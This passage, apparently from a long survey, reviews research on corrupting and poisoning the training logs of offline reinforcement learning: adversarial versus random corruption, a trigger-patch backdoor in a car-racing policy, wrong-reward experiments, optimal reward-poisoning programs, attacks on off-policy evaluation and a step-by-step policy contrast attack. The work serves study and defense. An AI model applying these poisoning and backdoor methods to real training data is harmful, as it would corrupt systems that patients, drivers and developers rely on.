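Yang and colleagues report that adversarial corruption caused larger average losses than random noise for every algorithm, with losses of 46% for IQL and 13.4% for behavior cloning. The extra damage came mainly from corrupted actions and next states. When states were corrupted, all six algorithms scored higher than under random noise, some only slightly. EDAC also did better with reversed rewards than with random ones, probably because reversing a reward doesn't change its size, while the random rewards were as large as 30.

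Behavior cloning's score with corrupted actions falls from 25.7 to 11.6 because errors in the same direction shift the average action. Suppose the right torque is 0.5 and 30% of the records are wrong. If the errors are random and lie between −0.4 and 0.4, they cancel out and the average stays at 0.5. If every wrong record errs by −0.4, the average drops to 0.38, even though the number of wrong records and the largest error are the same.

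Even this version is a limited simulation of a real attacker. It chooses records at random, alters each one separately, and minimizes another agent's value estimates rather than the performance of the victim's trained policy. An attacker who planned the changes together could do more damage while corrupting the same share of records, 30%.

### Smaller logs, mazes and random actions

Behavior cloning looks much less robust when data is scarce. Xu, Yang and colleagues cut the walking-robot datasets to 10% of their trajectories and the robot-hand datasets to 1%, and added a set of kitchen tasks that was already small. Cloning averaged 38.9 when only the rewards were corrupted, which is in effect its clean score because it doesn't use rewards. Its average fell to 27.2 with random noise in the states, 26.6 with random noise in the actions and 6.3 with adversarial actions. A smaller dataset has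 fewer similar, uncorrupted records to average out an error. The decision transformer did better, averaging 46.0, 38.5 and 22.1 in the same three tests.

Which fields are most harmful to corrupt also depends on the task. Yang and colleagues ran IQL on four mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot earns a reward only for reaching the goal. They corrupted 20% of the transitions, with milder noise in the states and next states. IQL averaged about 49 with corrupted actions, 18 with corrupted next states, 6 with corrupted rewards and 5 with corrupted states. It had tolerated false rewards on the walking robots, but it did not in these mazes, where true rewards are rare. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) still count IQL among the top performers on corrupted data, but report that even robust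 algorithms fail when states, or several fields at once, are corrupted.

*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test that corrupted only actions. The paper introduces DriftQL, which generates several candidate actions for each state, pulls them toward the logged action, pushes them apart from one another and favors those with high Q-values. The researchers compared it with ReBRAC, a later refinement of TD3+BC, on two tasks: moving a cube with a robot arm and steering a four-legged robot through a large maze. Both methods succeed more than 90% of the time on clean data. The researchers then replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with uniformly random ones.

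DriftQL did best at every level on the cube task. In the maze, ReBRAC was ahead at the milder levels and DriftQL at 40%. The results are encouraging evidence of tolerance to erratic behavior, but weaker evidence of tolerance to false records. Houssaini and colleagues changed how actions were chosen during data collection, so the logged rewards and next states presumably show accurately what the random actions did. Such data may even improve coverage by including the consequences of actions that a competent robot would avoid.

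### Scattered noise and consistent patterns

None of these experiments tests whether an algorithm would resist a consistent pattern in the data. Random errors can largely cancel out when an algorithm averages over many records. But if a pattern always appears with the same action, the algorithm can learn it like any other regularity.

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) put the same small red patch on 2.31% of the frames in a car-racing dataset. They patched only frames where the expert was accelerating and left every action correct. The cloned policy then accelerated on about 96% of frames with the patch, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch, the poisoned policy's average reward was 839, compared with 841 for the clean policy.

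Kalra and colleagues also tried pasting the same patch of random-looking pixels onto each poisoned frame, which gave the attacker about 80% control. They expected the attack to be much less likely to work if the pixels were redrawn for every frame, because the policy would have no fixed pattern to learn. Their racing policy takes images as input, while the walking robots' policies take joint angles, so the poisoning rates are not directly comparable. Still, behavior cloning lost 0.4% on average when 30% of transitions contained scattered noise, whereas a consistent mark on 2.31% of frames gave an attacker almost full control of the policy.

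## Why can offline reinforcement learning succeed with wrong rewards?

Li and colleagues found that an attacker who can rewrite every reward in a dataset often still can't control what the policy learns. When they replaced all the rewards in standard datasets with meaningless or misleading ones, many of the resulting policies still performed well, and some did better than policies trained on the true rewards.

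### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues used three kinds of wrong reward: zero for every transition, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. In the Hopper task, the agent normally receives 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for torque. Negated rewards therefore penalize staying upright and moving forward.

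The experiments covered IQL, CQL, the decision transformer, and two algorithms that are more explicitly pessimistic, ATAC and PSPI. ATAC trains a critic network to give value estimates that fit the logged data but rate the policy as low as possible relative to the logged behavior. The policy then maximizes those estimates. PSPI is similar, but its critic lowers the policy's estimated value itself, rather than its value relative to the logged behavior.

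The table gives ATAC's normalized scores on six of the 15 D4RL logs, averaged over ten training runs, with behavior cloning for comparison.

| Log | Cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
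| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper's medium log, ATAC scored above 90 with every wrong reward. Policies trained on negated rewards kept the robot upright for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the log itself. Wrong rewards did much more harm on Hopper's medium-replay log. With wrong rewards on HalfCheetah, ATAC scored about the same as behavior cloning on the medium log and well below it on the medium-expert log.

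Wrong rewards affected the other algorithms to different degrees. They hardly affected the decision transformer, which scored 76.6 on Walker2d's medium log with true rewards and between 75.5 and 75.8 with wrong ones. CQL scored 85.0 on Hopper's medium log with true rewards and 89.0 with negated ones, but only 36.9 with random ones.

IQL's results have a different explanation. If every reward is zero, its value estimates should all settle at zero. IQL then gives every logged action the same weight, so its weighted imitation becomes plain cloning. The scores mostly fit this. On Hopper's medium log, IQL with zero rewards scored 53.1 and cloning scored 53.3. So IQL can succeed with zero rewards because the log contains decent behavior to copy. Copying can't explain the result for ATAC, which beat cloning on the same log by about 40 points.

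Li and colleagues found similar results on 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. Each log held 110 trajectories, ten from a scripted expert and 100 from the same script with noise added. ATAC inserted a peg successfully 82% of the time with true rewards and 83–92% of the time with wrong ones, compared with 58% for cloning. But ATAC's success rate at opening a drawer fell from 72% to 35% when the rewards were zero, and CQL's success rate at opening a door fell from 82% to 7%.

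These scores somewhat overstate how well the algorithms would do in practice. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues tuned one or two settings that affect pessimism, separately for each log and each kind of reward, and kept the values that gave the best true score in trial runs. A developer who has no simulator and doesn't know the rewards are false could not do that.

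### How a penalty for leaving the data favors the longer path

Suppose Hopper can push gently or hard from the same state, and every reward in the log is zero. The logged trajectory continues for 1,000 steps after the gentle push but stops two steps after the hard one, and the log doesn't show what to do from there. The recorded rewards give an algorithm without pessimism no reason to prefer either push.

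Now add a penalty of 1 for every step outside the data. At γ = 0.99, staying outside forever costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the two pushes are worth:

gentle: −0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ × 100 ≈ −0.004

hard: −0.99² × 100 ≈ −98

The policy picks the gentle push, even though the rewards gave it no advantage. A cloned policy would tend to push hard if most of the logged pushes were hard.

With misleading rewards, the penalty has to be larger. If each logged step has a reward of −1 and each step outside the data also counts as −1, both pushes total about −100 and tie. If steps outside the data count as −2 instead, the gentle push still totals about −100, but the hard one falls to −198.

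A pessimistic algorithm favors policies that stay within the data over the long run, a tendency Li and colleagues call the *survival instinct*. Copying individual logged actions doesn't ensure that a policy stays there long-term, because the hard push is also in the log.

Surviving helps only if it goes along with doing the task well. In Hopper it usually does, because a fall ends the trajectory, and in the medium log a trajectory's score is almost proportional to its length. Li and colleagues call this a *length bias*. Every HalfCheetah trajectory lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, so staying in the data doesn't separate good running from bad. Medium-replay logs are also a problem, because they come from many policies of different quality and so give the learner many ways to survive, some of them poor. An expert log has little of this variety, so staying in the data means acting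 more or less like the expert.

The effect occurs without neural networks in a small grid world. The agent must reach a key and avoid lava, and the logged trajectories that touched lava stopped early. A pessimistic algorithm that stores its values in a table learned the same successful route from all three wrong rewards. Behavior cloning failed because it also copied the moves that led into the lava.

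### The formal result

Let μ be the distribution of states and actions in the data, r the true reward and r̃ the reward in the log, which may be wrong. Define a cost c(s, a) that equals 1 if the pair never occurs under μ and 0 if it does. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it:

maximize over π: V_r̃(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

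V_r̃(π) is the policy's expected discounted return under the logged reward, and V_c(π) is the expected discounted number of steps it spends outside the data.

Let Π(r̃, δ) be the set of policies that nearly solve this problem. Their return under r̃ is within δ of the best, and V_c is at most δ. The data distribution is *1/ε-positively biased* with respect to a set of rewards R̃ if, for every r̃ in R̃, every δ ≥ 0 and every policy π in Π(r̃, δ),

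V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ ε + O(δ)

Here π* is the best policy under the true reward, and O(δ) is a term that shrinks in proportion to δ. Any policy that stays in the data and does well on the wrong reward loses at most about ε on the true one. A small ε means a strong bias. If the optimal policy produced all the data, ε is zero and the bias is infinite, whatever the logged rewards are.

The main theorem says that if the data has this bias and the algorithm is pessimistic enough, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, with high probability,

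V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι)

In episodes of fixed length, the probability that π̂ ever leaves the data is also at most ι. The quantity ι shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The theorem assumes that the data cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit.

The proof relies on the fact that many reward functions match the log on the state-action pairs it contains but differ elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm must do nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of these functions, including one that subtracts a large penalty for every pair missing from the log. A policy that never leaves the data incurs no penalty, so the learned policy can do nearly as well only if it rarely leaves the data too. It must also do nearly as well on the logged reward. Together, these two properties place it in the set Π, and the positive bias then guarantees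 a good true return.

Li and colleagues call offline RL "doubly robust" because it can learn a near-optimal policy if either the rewards are correct or the data has a positive bias. The theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. One term in ι measures how much extra logged reward a policy could gain by straying slightly from the data. For a 1,000-step episode, the proved limit on that term is 2,001δ, which is tight only for a tiny δ. The analysis also leaves out the difficulty of finding a surviving policy. They prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms are pessimistic enough in the tabular case, but their proofs don't cover IQL, CQL or the decision transformer.

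The theorem also implies that a learned policy should behave safely if the data contain only safe states and some policy can stay within those states. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 logs from SafetyGymnasium, where simulated robots incur a cost for unsafe behavior. They deleted every transition with a cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the remaining data with the true rewards. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks, including one where it was right at the limit. The best specialized safety algorithm for each task stayed within the limit on seven. But ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit on tasks that involved moving in a circle. On this evidence, removing unsafe records is useful but does not guarantee safe behavior.

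### Why the recorded falls matter

Li and colleagues deleted the *terminal transitions*, the final steps in which the robot falls, from every Hopper and Walker2d log with wrong rewards. An attacker who edits only rewards would not make this change.

This matters because a terminal flag makes the algorithm value everything after a fall at exactly zero. Falling then becomes a supported way to end a trajectory. In the example with negated rewards, suppose the hard push ends in a recorded fall after two steps. It is now worth −1 − 0.99 = −1.99, while the gentle push is still worth about −100, so the algorithm would learn to fall over. D4RL also stores a placeholder instead of a real next state for these transitions, so removing only the flag would have left false next states in the data.

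To separate the effect of this deletion from the effect of wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also trained on true rewards with the falls removed. These are the scores on Walker2d's medium log:

| Algorithm | True rewards, falls kept | True rewards, falls removed | Zero rewards, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 |
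| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The missing falls barely affected ATAC and PSPI, but IQL lost half its score and CQL lost nearly all of it. Li and colleagues suspect that value learning becomes unstable without terminal signals. CQL's collapse on this log with zero rewards is therefore poor evidence that it needs correct rewards, since it also collapsed with correct ones.

The ablation also shows that most of ATAC's surprising gain with zero rewards on Hopper's random dataset came from removing the falls from the data. ATAC scored 5.6 with the original data and 22.6 with zero rewards and no falls. With true rewards and no falls, it scored 18.8.

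The table has no column for wrong rewards with the falls kept, and that is the dataset a reward attacker would actually produce.

### Results with fully negated rewards

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to that case. They negated either all the rewards or a random 30% of them, and got much worse results with full negation:

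| Log | Algorithm | True rewards | All negated | Random 30% negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | TD3+BC | 91.0 | 13.1 | 89.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | TD3+BC | 105.9 | 16.9 | 99.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | IQL | 44.3 | 1.1 | 43.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | CQL | 81.8 | 67.7 | 77.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | IQL | 80.2 | −0.2 | 78.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | CQL | 85.2 | 0.7 | 25.1 |

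Much of this result is consistent with the survival instinct, although it seems at first to contradict it. Three of the six logs are medium-replay logs, where Li and colleagues also saw IQL and CQL do badly with negated rewards. Another is a HalfCheetah log that mixes medium and expert behavior and has no length bias to help the agent.

The results do conflict on Hopper's medium-expert log. TD3+BC scored only 16.9 there, while all five algorithms that Li and colleagues tested scored between 88 and 96 with negated rewards. The algorithms and tuning differ, but Hopper's recorded falls may matter too. The attack by Xu, Gumaste and Singh changes only rewards, so presumably the falls stayed in the data and the policy could learn to escape its punishments quickly by falling. Nobody appears to have trained the same algorithm on negated rewards with and without the falls, which would settle the question.

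The two papers' theories largely agree. Xu, Gumaste and Singh also assume that an efficient algorithm picks nearly the best policy among those the data support. Negating all the rewards makes it pick nearly the worst of those policies, so the damage depends on how bad the worst one is. The worst supported policy may be nearly as good as the best in an expert log, but hardly better than random in a replay log.

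### Logs on which rewards matter

Researchers noticed that offline reinforcement learning can succeed with wrong rewards before they could explain why. Shin, Dragan and Brown wanted to test methods that learn a reward function from people's preferences. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), they report that replacing all rewards with zeros or a constant produced similar or better policies on many D4RL datasets. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), reports the same finding. Rewards did matter when the data were highly varied or came from several tasks. In one of their tests, the data show a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze, and the learner has to produce endless counterclockwise laps. No trajectory in the data contains a full lap, so merely staying within the data would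 not produce one.

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built datasets on which training with wrong rewards fails. They trained online agents on eight Meta-World tasks, stopped when the agents succeeded about half the time, and kept everything recorded up to that point. They then ran IQL on this data with true rewards and with the three wrong rewards from Li and colleagues. Averaged over the eight tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 86% of the time with true rewards, 10% with zero rewards, 9% with random rewards and 0.3% with negated rewards.

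Both sets of experiments used IQL and included a drawer-opening task. With the scripted and noisy demonstrations of Li and colleagues, success fell from 93% with true rewards to 84% with zero rewards and 52% with negated ones. On the log that Choi and colleagues collected, it fell from 100% to 26% with zero rewards and 0% with negated ones. The log of an agent that is still learning contains many failures, so copying it is a bad strategy. Li and colleagues also changed the simulator to end an episode on success. They note that without this change, all Meta-World trajectories would have the same length and the data would generally have no positive bias.

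*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025), a driving study, offers weaker evidence that the algorithm matters too. It reports that zero reward labels disturbed IQL and CQL much more than BPPO, an algorithm that gives more weight to actions with above-average returns. The suggested reason is that errors compound when an algorithm repeatedly builds value estimates from other value estimates. But the comparison is based on rewards during training, and the study notes that stable training does not guarantee better performance.

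### What a test of reward poisoning has to rule out

A policy may still work after someone corrupts its training rewards because it never depended on them, so its success doesn't necessarily show that it resisted the attack. For example, ATAC scores 94 on Hopper's medium dataset with no reward information. If it scored 92 there after a reward attack, that would be almost no evidence that a defense had worked.

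Random noise is also a weak test because it scales every average reward by the same factor. If an attacker negates a random share p of the rewards, the average reward for a given state and action changes from r to (1 − p)r − pr = (1 − 2p)r, which is 0.4r at p = 0.3. The best policy therefore stays the best while p is below one half, provided the log has enough similar records to average over. Above one half, the ranking reverses. Consistent with this, Xu, Gumaste and Singh found that learners usually did almost as well as on clean data when fewer than half the rewards were negated. On Hopper's medium-replay log, however, negating 30% of the rewards cut CQL's score from 85.2 to 25.1. A deliberate attacker can do more damage with the same total change by concentrating it on the rewards that determine which policy looks best.

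Li and colleagues therefore recommend training on wrong rewards alongside the true ones, and propose a measure of how little a dataset depends on its rewards:

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0)

J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on each wrong reward. With scores normalized so that 100 is the best, ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper's medium log and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert log. The Hopper log is therefore a poor place to test a reward attack, and the HalfCheetah log is much better. These values depend on the algorithm, and calculating them requires a way to measure true returns, so a hospital with only its own records could not easily do it.

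Some researchers now report such a baseline routinely. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives two reference scores for every offline task, one from IQL trained on the true rewards and one from IQL trained with every reward set to zero. If the two scores are close, the task can't show whether a learned reward function is good.

The same check helps interpret the earlier test in which random numbers replaced 30% of the rewards. IQL without reward information is roughly cloning, and IQL scored far above cloning in that test, so it must have learned a good deal from the remaining true rewards.

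### When the attacker supplies the behavior

The survival instinct limits an attacker who can change only rewards, because the policy tends to stay within the recorded behavior. It does not protect against an attacker who can add or delete recorded behavior.

Suppose an attacker adds many full-length trajectories in which Hopper stands still. Standing still becomes a well-supported way to survive, and zero rewards give an algorithm no basis for choosing hopping instead. With true rewards, the algorithm could still distinguish the two. But if the attacker also cuts the good trajectories short, even true rewards may not help. In the earlier example, deleting everything after the second step of the gentle push would make that push look as dangerous as the hard one. The penalty for leaving the data would then steer the policy away from good behavior, and a more pessimistic algorithm would avoid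 that behavior more strongly.

Li and colleagues did not test attacks of this kind, but they warn that if the data is biased against what the user wants, offline RL would learn the wrong behavior even from the right rewards. They give gender and racial biases as examples that a developer could not easily correct by relabeling the rewards. The same applies to poisoned data, because recalculating the rewards can remove false ones but does not change which behavior the attacker chose to include.

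## How can an attacker steer or ruin a policy without a trigger?

Random errors in a dataset partly cancel out, but an attacker can avoid this by choosing which records to alter and in which direction. If the learner is very simple, the attacker can calculate exactly the smallest change to the data that would succeed.

### The cheapest change to the rewards

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied an attacker who can read the whole log and knows how the learner works, but can change only the rewards. The learner keeps a table with one entry per state and action. It estimates average rewards and next-state probabilities from the log, then computes the best policy for that estimated world. The attacker picks a target policy π† and solves this problem:

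minimize over r: ‖r − r⁰‖_α

subject to: Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every state s and every other action a

Here r⁰ is the list of original rewards, r is the altered list, and Q holds the values the learner would compute from r. The margin ε is a small positive number that rules out ties. The exponent α sets how the attacker measures the total change to the rewards. This is the sum of the sizes of the changes when α = 1, and the square root of the sum of their squares when α = 2, which gives large single changes more weight.

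This problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima for a solver to get stuck in, so standard software finds the cheapest attack. The learner's reward estimate is an average of logged rewards, so it varies linearly with r. The estimated probabilities P̂ don't depend on the rewards at all. The max in the Bellman equation would normally spoil the linearity, but the constraint already makes the target action the best one in every state. The attacker can therefore replace the max with the value of the target action:

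Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′))

Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker can make this learner adopt any target policy by changing only the rewards, provided that every action appears at least once in every state. Few real logs meet this condition. When it holds, one method is to give every target action a reward of (1 − γ)ε and every other action −γε, which makes the target actions worth ε and all others worth 0.

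An attacker can install a nearly optimal policy with small changes to the data, but a terrible policy requires larger ones. Let Δ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's original value falls short of the best alternative's value plus ε. For T records and α = 1, the minimum size of the change is at most ½(1 + γ)ΔT and at least ½(1 − γ)Δn, where n is the count of the rarest state-action pair. These bounds are loose, differing by a factor of at least 199 at γ = 0.99.

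The smallest experiment uses a world with two states, where staying earns 1 and moving to the other state earns 0. The log has one record of each action in each state. The smallest change that makes the learner always move, with a margin of 1, swaps the two rewards and has a norm of 2 (with α = 2). Ma and colleagues also attacked two grid worlds. In one, they diverted the agent onto a different route to the goal with a change of norm 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. In the other, they sent it to a more distant goal with a change of norm 0.38, compared with 11.09.

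### One state and two actions

An example with a single decision shows what lets an attack succeed with small changes to the data. Suppose the log holds four records of action A, with a mean reward of 1.0, and one record of action B, with a reward of 0.5. The attacker wants B's mean reward to exceed A's by 0.1.

Raising B's only record to 1.1 requires a change of 0.6. Lowering A's mean to 0.4 instead requires a total change of 2.4, because the attacker must subtract 0.6 from each of four records. Rarely logged actions take less change to promote because each record has a large effect on the action's mean.

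Now suppose the learner is pessimistic and subtracts 1/√n from the mean of an action with n records. A is worth 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and B is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. B's value after the penalty has to reach 0.6 to lead by 0.1.

| Learner | Cost of raising B | Cost of lowering A |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the mean | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Uses the mean minus 1/√n | 1.1 | 4.4 |

The penalty nearly doubles the change in reward that the attack needs, but doesn't prevent the attack. If the log had no record of B, the penalty would be infinite and no change to the rewards would make the learner choose B. Instead of changing existing rewards, an attacker who can add records could add three extra records of B, each with a reward of 1.3. This would bring B's mean to 1.1 and lower its penalty to 0.5, the same as A's.

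The attack also depends on how the attacker measures the size of the change. With α = 1 and the plain mean, the smallest attack changes only B's record. With α = 2, the smallest attack spreads the change, raising B by 0.48 and lowering each record of A by 0.12. Ma and colleagues likewise found that attacks with α = 1 alter only a small fraction of the log.

### Steering a vehicle

Ma and colleagues extended the method to the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for continuous states and actions. The regulator assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and that the reward for each step is a quadratic function of them. The best policy then takes the action a = Ks + k in state s, where K is a matrix and k a vector.

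This structure limits the attacker, because no change to the rewards can make the controller learn a policy of another form. The target must also be the best policy for some permissible quadratic cost. Ma and colleagues ensure this by making up a cost, solving the control problem for it, and using the solution as the target. Once K and k are fixed, the equations that connect them to the learner's cost function are linear in the remaining unknowns.

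The attacker's problem is also harder to solve because the learner fits its cost function by solving its own optimization problem, with constraints that keep the quadratic cost from curving downward. Ma and colleagues move those constraints into the attacker's problem. The resulting problem is convex but has stricter constraints than the original, so its solution is a working attack that may change the data more than necessary.

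They tested this attack on a simulated vehicle with a log of 400 random steps. The clean policy drove the vehicle to the point (0, 0), and the attacker wanted it to go to (0, 1). The policy learned from the poisoned log matched the target to the reported precision. The changes to the rewards had a norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, so a typical reward of size 5.6 changed by about 0.04. Such small changes are enough because they all push the fitted cost function the same way.

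### Logs with several learners

Some logs record several machines acting together, such as cars at a junction, and each machine learns its own policy from the shared log. The reward for an action then depends on what the others do. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) have the attacker turn each learner's target action into a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the others do. For a single decision, the constraint for learner i is:

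Rᵢ(target action, others' actions) ≥ Rᵢ(any other action, others' actions) + ι

This condition must hold by a margin of ι, whatever the other agents do. When the problem has several steps, the condition uses Q-values instead of rewards. The attacker can still use a linear program to find the smallest change to the dataset that works.

Attacking each learner separately can waste effort. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, two learners choose between actions 1 and 2. Action 1 earns a learner a reward of 3 if the other learner also picks action 1, and a reward of 1 if the other picks action 2. Action 2 earns 2 and 0 in the same two cases. Action 1 is therefore always better by 1, so an attacker who wants the learners to choose it doesn't need to change the data. But an attacker who ignores the other learner's choices might see action 1 logged mostly with a reward of 1 and action 2 mostly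 with a reward of 2, and change the data unnecessarily.

Wu and colleagues also consider an attacker who doesn't know how cautiously the learner treats thin data. This attacker considers every game that fits the log within a margin of error, typically proportional to 1/√n. The target action's lowest plausible value must exceed the highest plausible value of every alternative. In the one-state example, with 1/√n as the margin of error, B's record would have to rise by 2.1 instead of 1.1. This larger change makes the attack work on optimistic learners as well as pessimistic ones.

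The attack also requires the log to contain every combination of actions in every state. If one is missing, the attacker cannot control some types of learner. Because there are so many combinations, poisoning some games requires very large changes to the log. Wu and colleagues construct cases in which the minimum change grows in proportion to nAⁿ⁻¹, for n learners with A actions each. With ten actions, going from two learners to four raises that factor from 20 to 4,000.

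An attacker who assumes more about the learners can impose a weaker condition on the target policies. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies two-player zero-sum games in which the attacker makes the target policies look like the unique Nash equilibrium. Each player's target policy then only has to be the best reply to the other's. The target need not be an equilibrium of the real game. The attack succeeds if every game that is plausible given the poisoned data has the target as its only equilibrium, and a linear program again finds the smallest change to the data that achieves this.

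### Falsifying a policy's test results

An attacker can also leave the policy alone and corrupt the estimate of how good it is. A hospital that cannot try out a treatment policy on patients may estimate the policy's value from old records, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. A corrupted estimate could get a bad policy approved or a good one rejected.

Many estimators reweight the logged trajectories. If the new policy would have been twice as likely as the old one to produce a certain trajectory, its return counts double. The weight is a product over all the steps:

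weight = π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π_b(a₂|s₂) × …

The evaluator often has to estimate the behavior policy π_b from the same log. If poisoned records lower the estimated probability of the logged action from 0.9 to 0.8 at each of ten steps, the trajectory's importance weight rises by a factor of about 3.2, even if all the rewards are true.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called DOPE that exploits this weakness and similar ones in estimators that use Q-functions. The attacker knows the log, the policy under evaluation and the estimation method. For each record, they calculate how much the final estimate would change if the record's state changed slightly, including the effect of refitting the models. They then alter the most influential records, each by a limited amount in its most harmful direction.

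Lobo and colleagues tested five estimators on simulated cancer and HIV treatment and three control tasks. Corrupting 3–5% of the logged states produced errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of the best HIV policy and more than 100% in Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley. Two estimators that divide by the sum of the weights were generally the most robust, probably because this limits the influence of any one trajectory, but one of them still had an error of 100% in Mountain Car.

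Random changes of the same size caused almost no error. Lobo and colleagues also tried choosing the records at random but changing each in its most harmful direction. On the two medical tasks, this worked nearly as well as the full attack, so direction mattered more than the choice of records. The experiments used linear value functions because the calculation requires a lot of computation for large networks.

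### When rewards cannot be poisoned cheaply

Ma and colleagues' guarantee that an attack always exists depends on the learner keeping its reward estimates in a table, where the attacker can change each one independently. If the learner generalizes between actions, some target policies may be impossible to induce. Suppose the available torques are −1, 0 and 1, and the learner fits a straight line to their values. The line will be flat or highest at one end whatever rewards the attacker chooses, so a torque of 0 can never be the single best choice.

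*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an exact test for linear Markov decision processes (linear MDPs), in which rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in a set of features. The result covers online learning, where the learner gathers new data over T episodes and the attacker alters rewards as they arrive. It does not cover fixed datasets. The test searches for false rewards that give the target action the largest possible lead ε over every alternative in each state that the target policy visits. The rewards for target actions must stay true, and the size of the reward parameters is limited.

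If the largest achievable ε is positive, the attacker can succeed with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than T, because they tamper only when the learner deviates from the target, and a learner that keeps improving deviates less and less. If ε is zero or negative, the total tampering needed to succeed grows in proportion to T, even against a standard learner with no defense.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the predictions on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. The attack achieved its goal in 97–100% of the cases the test classed as vulnerable and failed in 88–93% of those it classed as robust. The label describes the learned features rather than the robot, because the same simulator could fall into either class depending on the approximation.

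The boundary does not apply directly to an offline log. An offline attacker alters the log once, and every altered record counts toward the total change, but the attacker can also falsify the rewards of the target actions. Ma and colleagues' upper bound on the total change grows in proportion to the number of records, so a total change of that order is normal offline and does not mean that the log is safe. The three-torque example still applies offline because it depends only on what the learner can represent.

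### Reward attacks on deep offline learners

Exact attacks need a learner whose response the attacker can write down as equations. They also assume that it finds the best policy overall, while pessimistic deep learners look for the best policy that the log supports. Xu, Gumaste and Singh, whose results with negated rewards appear above, designed a reward attack for this situation, called the *policy contrast attack*. The attacker needs the full dataset but doesn't know which algorithm the victim will use. The attack works as follows:

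1. Train a bad policy on the log with all the rewards negated.
2. Train a good policy on the true rewards. Lower the rewards of logged actions close to its choices, train again to get a different good policy, and repeat until there are five.
3. Return to the original log. Raise the reward wherever the logged action is close to the bad policy's choice, by more the closer it is. Where it is instead close to a good policy's choice, set the reward to a low value.

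This gets around pessimism because the bad policy comes from the log, so a penalty for leaving the data doesn't apply to it. The survival instinct therefore offers no protection if some of the recorded behavior is bad. Pessimism also helps the attacker predict what an unknown algorithm will do, since it narrows the choice to supported policies. The attack then only has to reverse their ranking. If the good policy has a true return of 100 and the bad one 40, raising the bad one's apparent return by 31 and lowering the good one's by the same amount puts the bad one ahead, 71 to 69.

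Xu, Gumaste and Singh limited the total change in reward to the amount needed to negate a random 30% of the rewards, and limited each change to twice the largest reward in the log. They did not limit the share of transitions altered. They compared the attack with random negation and with two attacks adapted from online learning, random policy promotion and random policy inversion. Both adapted attacks build on arbitrary policies instead of supported ones. The scores are normalized averages over five training runs.

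| Log and victim | Clean | Random negation | Policy contrast | Random promotion | Random inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 89.0 | 81.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 88.2 | 97.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.7 | 43.9 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | 60.2 | 37.5 |
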